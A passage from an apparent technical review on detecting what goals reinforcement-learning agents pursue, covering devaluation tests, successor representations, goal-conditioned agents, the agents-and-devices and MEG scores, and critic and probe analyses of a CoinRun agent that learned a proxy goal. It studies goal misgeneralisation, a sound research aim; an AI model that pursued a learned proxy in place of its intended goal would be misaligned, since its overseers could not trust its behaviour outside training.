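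Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, translated classic rat experiments into grid mazes to study these differences. In one, the agent wanders at random and then learns that a certain square contains a reward. In the other, a barrier blocks the agent's usual route. Both test whether the agent's policy changes immediately, before it makes another trip from the start. Russek and colleagues stress that the learners differ in whether they can make this immediate change, not in how fast they learn.

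An agent could also pass without planning when it chooses. Russek and colleagues discuss learners that replay stored experiences between episodes. After room 1 drops to 0, a cached-value learner could replay its memory of stepping from door 1 into corridor 1, which it now values at 0, and lower its value for the door. The same kind of replay would correct the door's value after the corridors swap. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* used reward revaluation with 24 people to study this possibility.

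### What people do

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) reported evidence that people partly rely on a successor representation. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate this with a more lifelike game in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*. They mainly studied addiction, but one group, 130 light drinkers who looked for hidden cash in a virtual apartment, provides a test of ordinary choice.

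The apartment had ten states and four paths through it. Participants made 24 trips from the start to learn the best path, including four on which the game dictated their choices. They then made nine trips that began partway through, where they discovered any changes. In the test, they made five more trips from the start, each ending before they could see whether they had chosen well. The researchers analysed only participants who had learned the original best path, and included a control condition in which the best path stayed the same. Without that condition, forgetting or random exploration could look like successful adaptation.

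The participants adapted well when a reward changed, but when the transitions changed, they switched paths no more often than in the control condition. This matches the successor learner in the two-door example. The participants also adapted when the new reward was somewhere they had rarely gone, which a successor representation learned from their own choices would not predict.

Musial and colleagues considered two main explanations. One is that people plan with a model but learn about new transitions more slowly than about new rewards. The other is that people use a successor representation built from random choices instead of their own preferred path. In the two-door example, a random walker would enter the side room on half its visits to corridor 2. Its table would therefore give door 2 a value of 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5 after the change. This is more than 10, so an agent using the table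 would switch to door 2.

A version of the random-choice account that tracked only a few important states fitted the participants' choices slightly better than the planning account. Combining this version with cached values gave the best fit. Participants also responded faster after transition changes than after reward changes, which is unexpected if they were planning with a model. However, the researchers added the random-choice account after their original models didn't fit, and they say the data aren't enough to clearly distinguish it from planning with slow learning about transitions.

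A learner that fails a transition test might still have a model that hasn't yet updated. In Musial and colleagues' simulations, successor learners showed the predicted pattern only when they discounted later rewards heavily, and with weak discounting they failed every type of revaluation. Anyone testing an artificial agent should therefore simulate the candidate learners in the actual game before interpreting the result.

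Other participants played a version set in a virtual bar, where they collected drinks. Both light and heavy drinkers seemed to rely more on cached values in this setting.

### Revaluing a trained network

A frozen policy like the CoinRun agent's has no way to learn that the coin has lost its value, so the three-phase design doesn't transfer to it directly. The experimenter has to let the agent keep learning during the revaluation phase, give it a memory that lasts between episodes, or put information about the reward in its input.

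Continued learning creates a problem for neural networks that the two-door learners avoid by storing a separate number for each state. A neural network uses the same weights for every state. If it learns in the corridor that room 1 is worthless, the update may also lower its value for door 1, just because the two pictures look alike. The network would then pass the test without having connected the door to the room.

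A control like Adams and Dickinson's could fix this. To test whether an agent that runs right is pursuing the coin, an experimenter could briefly train one copy of the agent in small rooms where it loses a point for touching a coin, and another copy in similar rooms where it loses a point for touching an unrelated object, such as a crate. The experimenter would then freeze both copies' weights again and return them to ordinary levels with the coin at the right-hand end. If the first copy stops going right and the second carries on, the agent was probably running right partly because of the coin's value. The crate should resemble the rest of the level about as much as the coin does, or general caution could still explain the difference.

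If both copies keep running right, there are at least two explanations. The agent may be pursuing the right-hand end, or it may have learned to run right because this led to coins and now do so out of habit. Moving the coin can't separate these explanations, because either kind of agent would run past it. Devaluation gives clear evidence only when behaviour changes, and only if the control works.

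### Agents built with a replaceable goal

A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), chooses an action from the current state s and a goal g given as input, such as a location or a picture of the desired result. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines such a goal as a compact code that the policy receives, paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. Training varies the goal and rewards the agent according to the one it was given. In the same state, one goal may require going left and another going right, so the network can't do well without using the code.

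A value function can take a goal as input in the same way. V(s, g) estimates the return from state s when the goal is g, and researchers call a single network that covers many goals a universal value function. It still caches values, but for many goals instead of one. The agent can switch doors at once if the experimenter changes g from room 1 to room 2, but if the corridors swap, the values for both goals are out of date.

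Successor features provide a different kind of slot. They apply the idea of the successor representation to features of states, such as whether the agent has just picked up a key or opened a chest. If φ lists the features of a state, ψ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of each feature after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, R = φ · w, the return is the same weighted sum of their totals:

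Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w.

Suppose going left in a maze leads to 3 keys and 1 chest, and going right leads to 1 key and 2 chests. With a weight of 0 on keys and 1 on chests, left is worth 1 and right is worth 2, so the agent goes right. Swapping the weights makes left worth 3 and right worth 1, so the agent goes left. An experimenter could therefore deliberately give this agent the goal of collecting keys without changing any of its predictions.

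The separation is limited because ψ still predicts what happens under an old policy. Carvalho and colleagues describe a partial remedy called generalised policy improvement. The agent keeps predictions for several policies and rates each action by the highest value any of them gives under the current weights. The reward also has to be a weighted sum of the chosen features, so the goal of collecting keys only while chests remain would need its own feature.

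*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) represents a goal by its distance in time from every state. This distance is d*(s, g) = log_γ V*(s, g), where γ is the discount factor and V* is the best achievable value when reaching the goal earns 1. If nothing happens by chance, the distance is the number of steps on the shortest path. In a corridor with cells 0 to 10, the representation of cell 3 would be the list 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. An agent in cell 5 trying to reach cell 3 should step left, because the entry for cell 4 is 1 and the entry for cell 6 is 3.

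They prove that this code always contains enough information for an optimal policy, and that two noisy pictures of the same underlying state receive the same code. Listing every distance is impractical in a large environment, so their method learns a vector for each state and another for each goal. It trains the product of the two to estimate the goal-conditioned value, and gives the goal vector to a separate policy. Unlike successor features, the distances assume the best possible route instead of the route one fixed policy would take.

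Park and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated robot tasks. In one comparison on 13 tasks without images, the average score was 41 with the learned code and 34 with the original description of the goal. With images, the learned code did best or tied for best on five of seven tasks. It scored 0 on the other two, both puzzles, where a policy that received the raw goal image scored 22 and 65. They attribute the scores of 0 mainly to the policy processing the current image and the goal separately, since a policy with the original images also scored 0 when it processed them separately.

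An experimenter who saw only those zeros might conclude that the agent couldn't solve the puzzles, when the difficulty seems to lie in how the network combines the goal with its observations. Besides the goal, the code includes the distance to it from everywhere else in the maze, so a new wall would make the code wrong even if the goal stayed the same.

Agents trained for one task have no comparable built-in slot. As Colas and colleagues note, an agent in the standard setting receives rewards for its moves but never has access to the reward function itself. If the coin earns the reward in every training level, training doesn't require the network to store "coin" where "key" could replace it. A slot may still form, like the stored target cell in one of the two identical-looking agents described earlier.

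### A known goal as a check on other methods

A goal-conditioned agent is a useful test case for other methods because the experimenter chooses its goal input. The experimenter records the agent pursuing various goals, hides the labels, and asks someone to recover the goals from its play or activations. If a scoring method identifies the key as the agent's goal when the input specified the coin, the method may be wrong.

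A goal-conditioned agent can misgeneralise too. If every blue goal was on the left in training, the agent might still go left when given a blue goal on the right. So the experimenter first needs to vary the goal and its position independently, and keep only cases in which the agent reliably goes to the goal specified in its input.

The main danger in testing activations is using a test that is too easy to pass. A probe that finds the goal in an early layer may have found only a copy of the input. A stronger check is to run the agent with goal A, replace some of its activations with those from a run in the same state with goal B, and see whether it acts as it normally does when given B. Unlike with an ordinary agent, the experimenter knows exactly what that behaviour looks like.

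To check for false positives, the experimenter could also train a second agent with the same architecture and a goal input that changes at random but has no effect on the reward. A probe might still read the goal from this agent's activations, but changing it shouldn't affect where the agent goes. A method that reports a goal representation in both agents is probably detecting information that the agent doesn't use.

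A method that passes these checks may still fail on an agent like CoinRun's. Training forces a goal-conditioned network to distinguish its goals, so they may be much easier to find than a single goal that never changed. Failing the checks is more informative, because a method that can't recover a goal the experimenter supplied deserves little trust when the goal is unknown.

### Why fast relearning is weak evidence

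A simpler test is to change the reward, continue training and measure how quickly the agent adapts. Unlike in Adams and Dickinson's experiment, the agent gets feedback throughout. An agent that took 10,000 episodes to learn one goal may need only 500 to learn another, but this doesn't by itself show that it kept its skills and replaced its goal, because several things can make relearning fast.

In *Temporally Extended Successor Representations*, Sargent, Barry and colleagues (2022) measured relearning in three grid mazes with two possible goal locations. Agents gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for stepping into lava, which also ended the episode. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes with the reward in one location, then another 10,000 with it in the other. The study compared five types of agent, with 50 random seeds for each. Some types used cached values and others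 used a successor representation. In each of these two groups, one type also learned how many times to repeat an action before choosing again, up to seven times.

The successor agent that learned to repeat actions adapted fastest after the reward moved. Before the move, it had learned about as fast as the cached-value agent that could also repeat actions, so its advantage came from how it handled the change. In the hardest maze, it relearned the shortest route about 3.5 times as fast as the next-best agent. The plain successor agent also stored rewards separately from its predictions, but on average it didn't find the best policy in that maze within 10,000 episodes. The cached-value agent that repeated actions apparently did better than the plain successor agent.

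A neatly separated goal was therefore not enough for fast relearning, because the agent also had to find the new reward. Sargent and colleagues suggest that repeating actions helped by carrying the agent further across the maze, while the cached-value agents kept returning to the old location. An agent whose usual route happened to pass the new location would have adapted quickly even without any special structure.

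Fast relearning can have many explanations. For example, suppose brief training on levels with the coin on the left teaches the right-going agent from the corridor to fetch coins from anywhere.

| Explanation | What happened | Comparison that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable capability | It kept its timing at the gate and learned a new target | Retrain an agent that has the same gate skill but had a different goal |
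| Reweighted goal | It already valued the coin a little, and training increased that value | Measure its detours for coins before retraining |
| Easy task | Almost any network would learn these levels quickly | Train a new network on them from scratch |
| Lucky exploration | It met the new reward early by accident | Count episodes from its first few rewards instead of from the start of retraining |

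These explanations can all be partly true. The comparison with a new network matters most, because without it even the claim that the agent reused something has little support. If the new network learns the task much more slowly, the original agent probably brought something useful to it. That would support Shah and colleagues' use of brief retraining as a test of capability, but it wouldn't show what the agent was pursuing before retraining.

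Slow relearning is just as ambiguous, because the old goal may be hard to remove or the agent may favor its old route so strongly that it rarely explores. Researchers could compensate for the lack of exploration by placing the agent near the new reward a few times, but then the score would also depend on how much help it got. Weight transplants, which researchers have tried with an agent that plays the game Craftax, are a more direct way to study which parts of a network carry over.

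## Scoring how well a goal explains behaviour

In most of the experiments so far, a person has to judge whether an agent's path looks purposeful. Scoring methods replace part of that judgement by calculating how well a candidate goal accounts for the moves in a record of play, then comparing the result with a baseline. No such calculation can separate goals that predict the same moves, so unidentifiability remains. The choice of baseline also matters a great deal. Researchers have used simple rules, random play, and the best an agent could do given its own skills.

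### Agents and devices

Some behaviour is easier to predict from a goal and some from a mechanism. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss a falling stone in *Agents and Devices*. Newton's laws explain why the stone follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. For the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a list of the network's weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the room near 20 degrees" and "if it's below 20, start heating" are about equally simple.

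To turn this into a calculation, they define two mixtures. A mixture averages the predictions of many models, weighted by how plausible each model was beforehand. The device mixture contains rules d that map observations directly to actions. The agent mixture contains goals u, each with a planner that usually takes a best action for that goal and sometimes takes another. For a path τ, with prior weights w,

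p_dev(τ) = Σ w_d p(τ | d) and p_agt(τ) = Σ w_u p(τ | u).

If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, the probability that the path came from an agent is

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

The experimenter needs the record of observations and actions, a model of the game to work out the best actions, a list of goals and a class of rules. The calculation also gives a probability for each goal on the list.

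Suppose an agent makes four moves through a maze of 25 cells, any of which could be its goal. A device that picks among four directions at random produces this path with probability (1/4)⁴, or about 0.0039. Suppose also that only one move at each step is on a shortest route to the cell where the path ends, and that an agent seeking that cell makes this move with probability 0.9. It produces the path with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. Multiplying by the prior of 1/25 gives about 0.026. The other 24 goals can only add to this, so the path is at least 6.7 times as probable under the agent mixture as under the random device, and P(agent | τ) is at least 0.87.

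Random play is easy to beat, though. The devices that Orseau and colleagues used choose each move based on the type of cell ahead and the previous move. Their mixture starts with no preference among the four actions. If a device has gone right all n times it has been in a situation, the mixture gives "right" a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4) the next time. Four steps right along an open corridor therefore get 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 = 1/35, or about 0.029, slightly more than the seeker's 0.026. If the agent instead takes two steps right, meets a wall and takes two steps down, the mixture gives only 1/160, or about 0.006, so a route with turns is somewhat better evidence of a goal than a straight run, which is almost no evidence.

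Orseau and colleagues tested the method on paths they designed themselves, in a grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. The scores below are negative log-probabilities, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| Path | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
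| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Switching balloons midway, if the model allows only one goal | 64.5 | 92.1 |
| The same path, if the model allows the goal to change | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The method still classifies the slow route to the balloon as the work of an agent, so it doesn't simply reward skill. The path that switches balloons shows a limitation, because its classification depends entirely on whether the experimenter thought of goals that change. The method also has no third option, so it gives the random path a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device even though neither mixture explains that path well.

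Langosco and colleagues based their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation on this comparison. A policy misgeneralises if it earns low reward in the test and its test paths are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. They checked the definition with scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid, where any accessible cell could be the goal.

| Path | Agents | Devices | P(agent) |
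|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual cell, shortest route to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest route to the old cell | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest route to the new cell | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| New starting point, random moves unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The definition sorts the cases correctly, but it needs the low test reward to distinguish the misdirected path from the successful one, because both have a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The capability failure's low score of 0.0674 means that no goal helped to predict the moves. The device rules apparently didn't help much either, since the device mixture's negative log-probability of 69 is about the same as the 50 × ln 4 = 69.3 from guessing each of 50 moves with probability 1/4.

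In these scripted paths, the proxy is a place, as it is for the agent that learned to go to a corner of the maze. A proxy that is a direction would be harder for the method to recognise. The agent that learned to go right in the corridor steps right unless the gate ahead is shut, and the device mixture contains rules of almost exactly this type. The method would probably classify this agent as a device, so its run past the coin would not count as goal misgeneralisation, even though it times the gate well.

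A richer class of devices makes this problem worse. If the class contains every computable rule, with shorter programs more probable, it also contains programs that take a goal and work out the best action. Describing an agent as a device then adds only the length of such a program to the description, so the evidence for an agent can never exceed a fixed limit. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs, which weakens the effect. Langosco and colleagues add that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

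### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random play instead of a class of rules. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts with a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. It then works as follows:

1. List every level of average utility that some policy could achieve.
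2. For each level, find the policy that achieves it while otherwise acting as randomly as possible. These policies represent agents that pursue U with different degrees of competence.
3. Find the one that best predicts the real agent's actions.
4. Subtract the predictive accuracy of uniform guessing.

In symbols, for a policy π that chooses among |A| actions at each step,

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[Σ (log π′(a | s) − log(1/|A|))],

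where the maximum is over the policies π′ from step 2, and the sum is over the agent's decisions. For a single decision, π′ chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β measures how reliably it pursues U, with β = 0 giving random play. In longer games, an algorithm raises β if the real agent earns more utility than the model policy and lowers it if the agent earns less, until the two match.

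One example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best-fitting model has β = ln 2 and also moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is −0.50 under this model and −0.69 under random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69.

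The score ranges from zero to log |A| per decision. It doesn't change if all utilities double. But longer games allow higher scores, so a score of 20 in one game and 5 in another doesn't show that the first agent was more goal-directed.

MEG can compare how well two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, explain the same behaviour. For example, an agent might make a single decision at a junction, where it sees a coin on the left or the right and always goes right.

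| Levels in the test | Score for getting the coin | Score for going right |
|---|---|---|
| Coin always on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Coin on either side, equally often | 0 | 0.69 |
| Coin always on the left | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When the coin can be on either side, going right predicts the agent's choices perfectly and getting the coin predicts nothing. The high score for the coin in the last row comes from a negative β, which describes an agent that reliably avoids the coin. MacDermott and colleagues note that their measure treats pursuing and avoiding an outcome alike, and that making the score negative when the agent does worse than random would distinguish them. An experimenter who moves the coin to the far left of every level needs this correction.

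If no candidate goal is available, the experimenter can search a family of utility functions and report the highest score. These functions must not depend on the agent's actions. Otherwise, any policy that always acts the same way in the same state gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Searching utilities over positions or other outcomes avoids this, but the score may be misleadingly low if the agent is pursuing something the experimenter didn't include.

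MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blows it upwards. The goal is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. They calculated scores for optimal policies with goal regions of different sizes, and for policies that sometimes acted at random. For the unknown-utility version, they represented utilities over positions with a small neural network.

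| Policy | Score for the game's reward | Highest score found for any utility |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| Noise level (ε) of 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| Noise level of 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| Noise level of 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| Noise level of 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

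In the first row, the utility function found by the search explains the behaviour slightly less well than the game's real reward does. The search can miss the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound on the best possible score. Enlarging the goal generally reduced the score for the real reward, because more policies succeed at an easier task, which makes success weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal.

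At a noise level of 0.1, the policy still mostly acted to maximise the game's reward, but its score for that reward fell to 2.4, while another utility function scored 26.1. The cliff probably explains much of this result. The model policies from step 2 make fewer mistakes where mistakes lose more reward, but the noisy policy made them equally often everywhere, including beside the cliff. To match its low average reward, a model policy has to act almost at random, so it predicts the agent's other moves badly. A low score may therefore mean only that the agent's mistakes don't follow the pattern built into the measure. This is a serious weakness for separating goals from capabilities, because a clumsy agent can look as if it isn't pursuing the goal at all.

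MEG also has trouble distinguishing means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect an outcome only through some earlier state, its MEG score for the earlier state is at least as high as its score for the outcome. Suppose an agent collects keys in the first half of a game, and in the second half the game automatically opens a chest for each key. An agent whose goal is open chests would score at least as high for keys as for open chests. Only a version of the game in which the two goals require different actions could show which one the agent pursues.

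The results also depend on which states the agent visits. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of the game in different places and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour after deliberately changing the environment might distinguish real goals from proxies, but leave this to future work. The method also requires running other policies in the game, which may take too much computation in games with many possible states.

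### Measuring how much of its ability an agent uses

An agent may do badly because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations by measuring the relevant skills first. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_best] − E[R_random]).

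E[R_π] is the agent's average return on the task, E[R_random] is the average return from random actions, and E[R_best] is the highest average return possible for an agent with the same relevant capabilities. A score of 1 means the agent used its abilities fully, even if it did the task imperfectly. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance, and a score above 1 means the experimenter underestimated the agent's abilities.

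Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. Choosing at random gives an average of 16 cm. The best tower is 18 cm, but the agent's measurements are imprecise, so the highest average it could achieve is 17.6 cm. If the agent averages 17 cm, its score is (17 − 16)/(17.6 − 16), or about 0.63.

Everitt and colleagues tested language models, not game-playing networks trained by reinforcement learning. The models issued text commands to measure and stack three, four or five virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height, but a model could measure the same block any number of times.

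The tower-building task tested whether a model gathered enough information. A separate task asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. The researchers then simulated what the model could have achieved:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's tower-building runs.
2. Add to each height an error drawn from the model's results in the height task.
3. Choose the two blocks with the highest estimates, and record their true combined height.
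4. For the baseline, choose any two of the blocks at random and record their combined height.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times.

Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, given the height of every block. Its subtasks were to think of possible arrangements, calculate tower heights and choose the best arrangement. A third task also required the model to build the towers. There was a 20 per cent chance that a random action would replace the one the model chose, and a 20 per cent chance that the feedback would include an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The last task combined building with measuring.

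The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models didn't use their abilities fully. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, too close to 1 for the researchers to be certain they fell short. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

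*GDM paper*, a forum comment on the study, puts the scores of Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 above 95 per cent and GPT-4's above 70 per cent, which it says leaves little room to detect greater goal-directedness in later models. It adds that the method works only when a task divides cleanly into subtasks that predict performance on the whole task. The study also excluded runs in which a model failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. The larger models rarely failed in this way, but a model that wanders away from its task may be one that lacks goal-directedness, so the smaller models' scores may be too high.

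Applying the measure to a CoinRun agent would be difficult because the agent can't follow an instruction to fetch a coin from the left. The experimenter could instead estimate its ability by briefly retraining copies of it, as Shah and colleagues suggest. Suppose the retrained copies collect 90 per cent of relocated coins, the original agent 14 per cent and random play 5 per cent. The original's score for the coin is then (14 − 5)/(90 − 5), or about 0.11. If its score for reaching the right-hand end is close to 1, the two scores would be good evidence that it could fetch relocated coins but used its skills for something else. The evidence would be weaker if the copies only learned to fetch relocated coins during the retraining.

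A high score for one goal doesn't rule out a weaker attraction to something else. Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key in some of the grids that their language-model agent had to cross. When two routes to the exit were equally short and only one passed the key, the agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. A score for reaching the exit wouldn't reflect this preference, since both routes are equally good. In another set of grids, where the agent reached the exit 98.9 per cent of the time, 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Some of those moves would have gone that way by chance, but examining an agent's errors is still an easy way to find candidate goals that the experimenter hasn't scored.

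### Missing cheese, black holes and finer goals

Rajcic and Søgaard test behavioural definitions of goal-directedness on unusual cases, such as a mouse in a grid without cheese. No route gets the mouse closer to cheese, so every route is optimal, and a mouse that wanders at random is indistinguishable from one that seeks cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that under a definition based on optimal behaviour, any agent is therefore goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence, unless the definition includes some qualification.

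MEG doesn't have this result. If no action affects utility, all policies achieve the same utility, and the most random of them is uniform guessing, so every agent scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that zero is also the highest possible score in such a grid, so all behaviours are equally directed towards the cheese. But MEG measures an amount of evidence, and zero means that the moves provide none. Their point would be a problem if MEG were a percentage of the maximum. The measure of Everitt and colleagues is a proportion, and here it becomes 0/0, which is reasonable because the test can't reveal anything.

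A more difficult case is a mouse that searches an empty grid carefully because it expects to find cheese. MEG still gives it a score of zero if the only grid in the test is empty. Adding grids that sometimes contain cheese would fix this, since careful searching would then help the mouse find it. Another solution is to use the general definition in Orseau and colleagues, which allows the planner to have uncertain beliefs about its environment. The mouse's search could then be the best action given its beliefs. Their experiments didn't use this option, which requires the experimenter to specify the beliefs as well as the goal.

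Another mouse will reach a black hole whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the MEG score depends on how we model the situation and what we count as affecting utility. If utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the hole, every policy earns the same utility and the score is zero, as in the empty grid. If reaching the hole sooner is worth more, a mouse that takes the shortest path gets a positive score. The score does depend on the model, but these are two different goals, and it seems right that the same path supports one and not the other.

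Rajcic and Søgaard also have two mice compete for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and calculating this soon becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. The objection applies to board games and Pong, where the agent has an opponent. An experimenter can often avoid it by keeping the opponent's policy fixed, which makes the opponent part of the environment. The score then describes the agent's behaviour only against that opponent.

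Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. If two descriptions of a goal, such as "this piece of cheese" and "any cheese", predict the same moves in every test, MEG gives them equal scores, while the agents-and-devices method favours the one with the higher prior. Replacing the cheese with another piece would distinguish these two descriptions, but someone has to think of the difference before they can test for it.

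When candidate goals do make different predictions, MEG can favour a goal that is too specific. The CliffWorld policy with a goal of four squares was optimal for reaching any of them, but it always headed for the nearest ones. It scored 18.9 for the real reward and 35.4 for the best utility function that the search found. MacDermott and colleagues explain that a narrower goal, which rewards only the nearer squares, fits the policy just as well and is harder to achieve by accident. By the same reasoning, a mouse that likes all cheese but always eats the nearest piece would appear to want only the nearest piece. Moving the agent's starting point would help, because other squares would then be nearest. MacDermott and colleagues mention a penalty on complicated utility functions as an alternative way to prevent overfitting. This might also favour the broader goal, but the experimenter would have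 to choose the size of the penalty, which could determine which goal scores highest.

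## Reading a goal from the value function and from activations

Scoring methods work from a record of play. An experimenter who also has the trained network can examine the numbers it computes when choosing an action. In an actor-critic agent, the critic is the obvious place to start because its estimates rise and fall as the agent moves through a level.

### The critic's estimates in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues examined the critic of the CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right. They took 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and averaged the critic's value estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else. Whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference at any stage.

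A critic estimates the return the agent will get by following its current policy, so its output isn't a direct measure of the agent's preferences. This agent usually runs past a coin in the middle of a level, so even an accurate critic would give such a coin little value. The critic is more clearly wrong at the end of a level when there is no coin there, because it still predicts a high return even though there is no reward to collect.

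The actor and critic had learned different proxies. In the permeable-wall test, the agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. If the actor had pursued whatever the critic rated highest, the agent would have stopped there or turned back.

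The actor and the critic can learn different proxies because they share only part of the network. Both use the same convolutional layers, which turn the image into features, but each has its own output layers. Langosco and colleagues attribute the mismatch to different inductive biases, meaning that the two parts tend to learn different patterns from the same experience.

The actor and critic may differ because they have different jobs. With a coin worth 10 and a discount factor of 0.999, an agent that is sure to succeed has an expected return of 9.05 when it is 100 steps from the coin and 9.90 when it is 10 steps away. The critic therefore has to estimate how near the end is, and the end wall is a good sign of that. The actor only has to select an action, and moving right in some way is usually a good choice whether or not the wall is in view. Touching the coin ended every successful training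 episode, so the agent never encountered what lay beyond the wall, and nothing in training forced the actor and critic to be consistent there.

More training could make the actor and critic agree again. Suppose the critic's estimate is 9.9 at the wall and 9.0 beyond it. The temporal-difference error for stepping through is 0.999 × 9.0 − 9.9, or about −0.91, so training would make that step less likely. If the weights are frozen, the mismatch remains, so reading a goal from value estimates makes more sense for an agent that chooses actions by comparing those estimates.

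### Tracing an estimate back to the image

Attribution methods, like the importance maps of the Pong agents, trace an output back to parts of the image. The simplest method measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. When Langosco and colleagues applied it to the critic, the end wall showed at least as strong an effect as the coin. They could rarely make sense of whether a region raised or lowered the critic's estimate, so they used only the size of the effect, and they don't rule out that the coin mattered somewhat.

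In an analysis published in 2020, researchers traced another CoinRun network's value estimate to a hidden layer instead of to pixels. They grouped that layer's units into features, some of which responded to coins, to buzzsaws and to enemies moving left. Coins usually raised the estimated chance of success and enemies lowered it. The estimate once jumped from 95 to 98 per cent for a single frame because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall as a coin.

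So the coin does seem to have influenced that critic, though the researchers had trained a different network on a slightly different version of the game. They also pointed out a difficulty when coins and long walls appear together. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The second network would appear to have learned an aversion to walls, even though both give the same estimates in every training level.

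The same researchers checked their features by editing the network. They changed the weights of the next layer so that it could no longer receive the buzzsaw feature, then ran the agent on 10,000 levels. Deaths from buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent of levels, while other failures hardly changed. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the unedited agent died on them in 32.20 per cent of levels. The network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, so finding one feature for an object doesn't mean finding all the information the network has about it. The edit also removed part of a skill, so it provides little evidence about what the agent was pursuing.

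### How a probe works

Attribution starts from an output and looks for what influenced it. Probing starts from a quantity the experimenter has in mind and tests whether the activations contain it:

1. Choose a candidate goal, such as the position of the coin, and at least one rival, such as the right-hand end.
2. Generate levels in which the candidate varies, and run the agent with frozen weights.
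3. At each step, record the activations of one layer and label the state with the candidate's true value.
4. Train the probe on some of the levels. A linear probe predicts the label as w · a + b, where a lists the activations and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b.
5. Test the probe on other levels. The split has to be between levels and not between frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.
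6. Repeat the test with controls.

Step 2 rules out the most important case for CoinRun, where the coin is in the same cell in every level. If that is cell 10, a probe that ignores the activations and always outputs "10" scores 100 per cent. The same problem affects the right-going agent described earlier that stores its target cell in a few units. Those units hold the same number in every frame, so a probe can't distinguish them from any other constant. Probing therefore suits agents whose targets change.

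Even a probe that locates the coin perfectly in varied levels doesn't show that the agent uses the coin's position. Suppose the right-goer is in cell x of the corridor, the coin is in cell c, and two of the network's units compute c + x and c − x. The next layer subtracts the second from the first to get 2x, and uses the result to check whether the gate is in the next cell. A probe can recover c by taking half the sum of the same two units. With the agent in cell 7, the numbers are as follows.

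| Coin's cell | First unit | Second unit | Difference, used by the agent | Half the sum, read by the probe |
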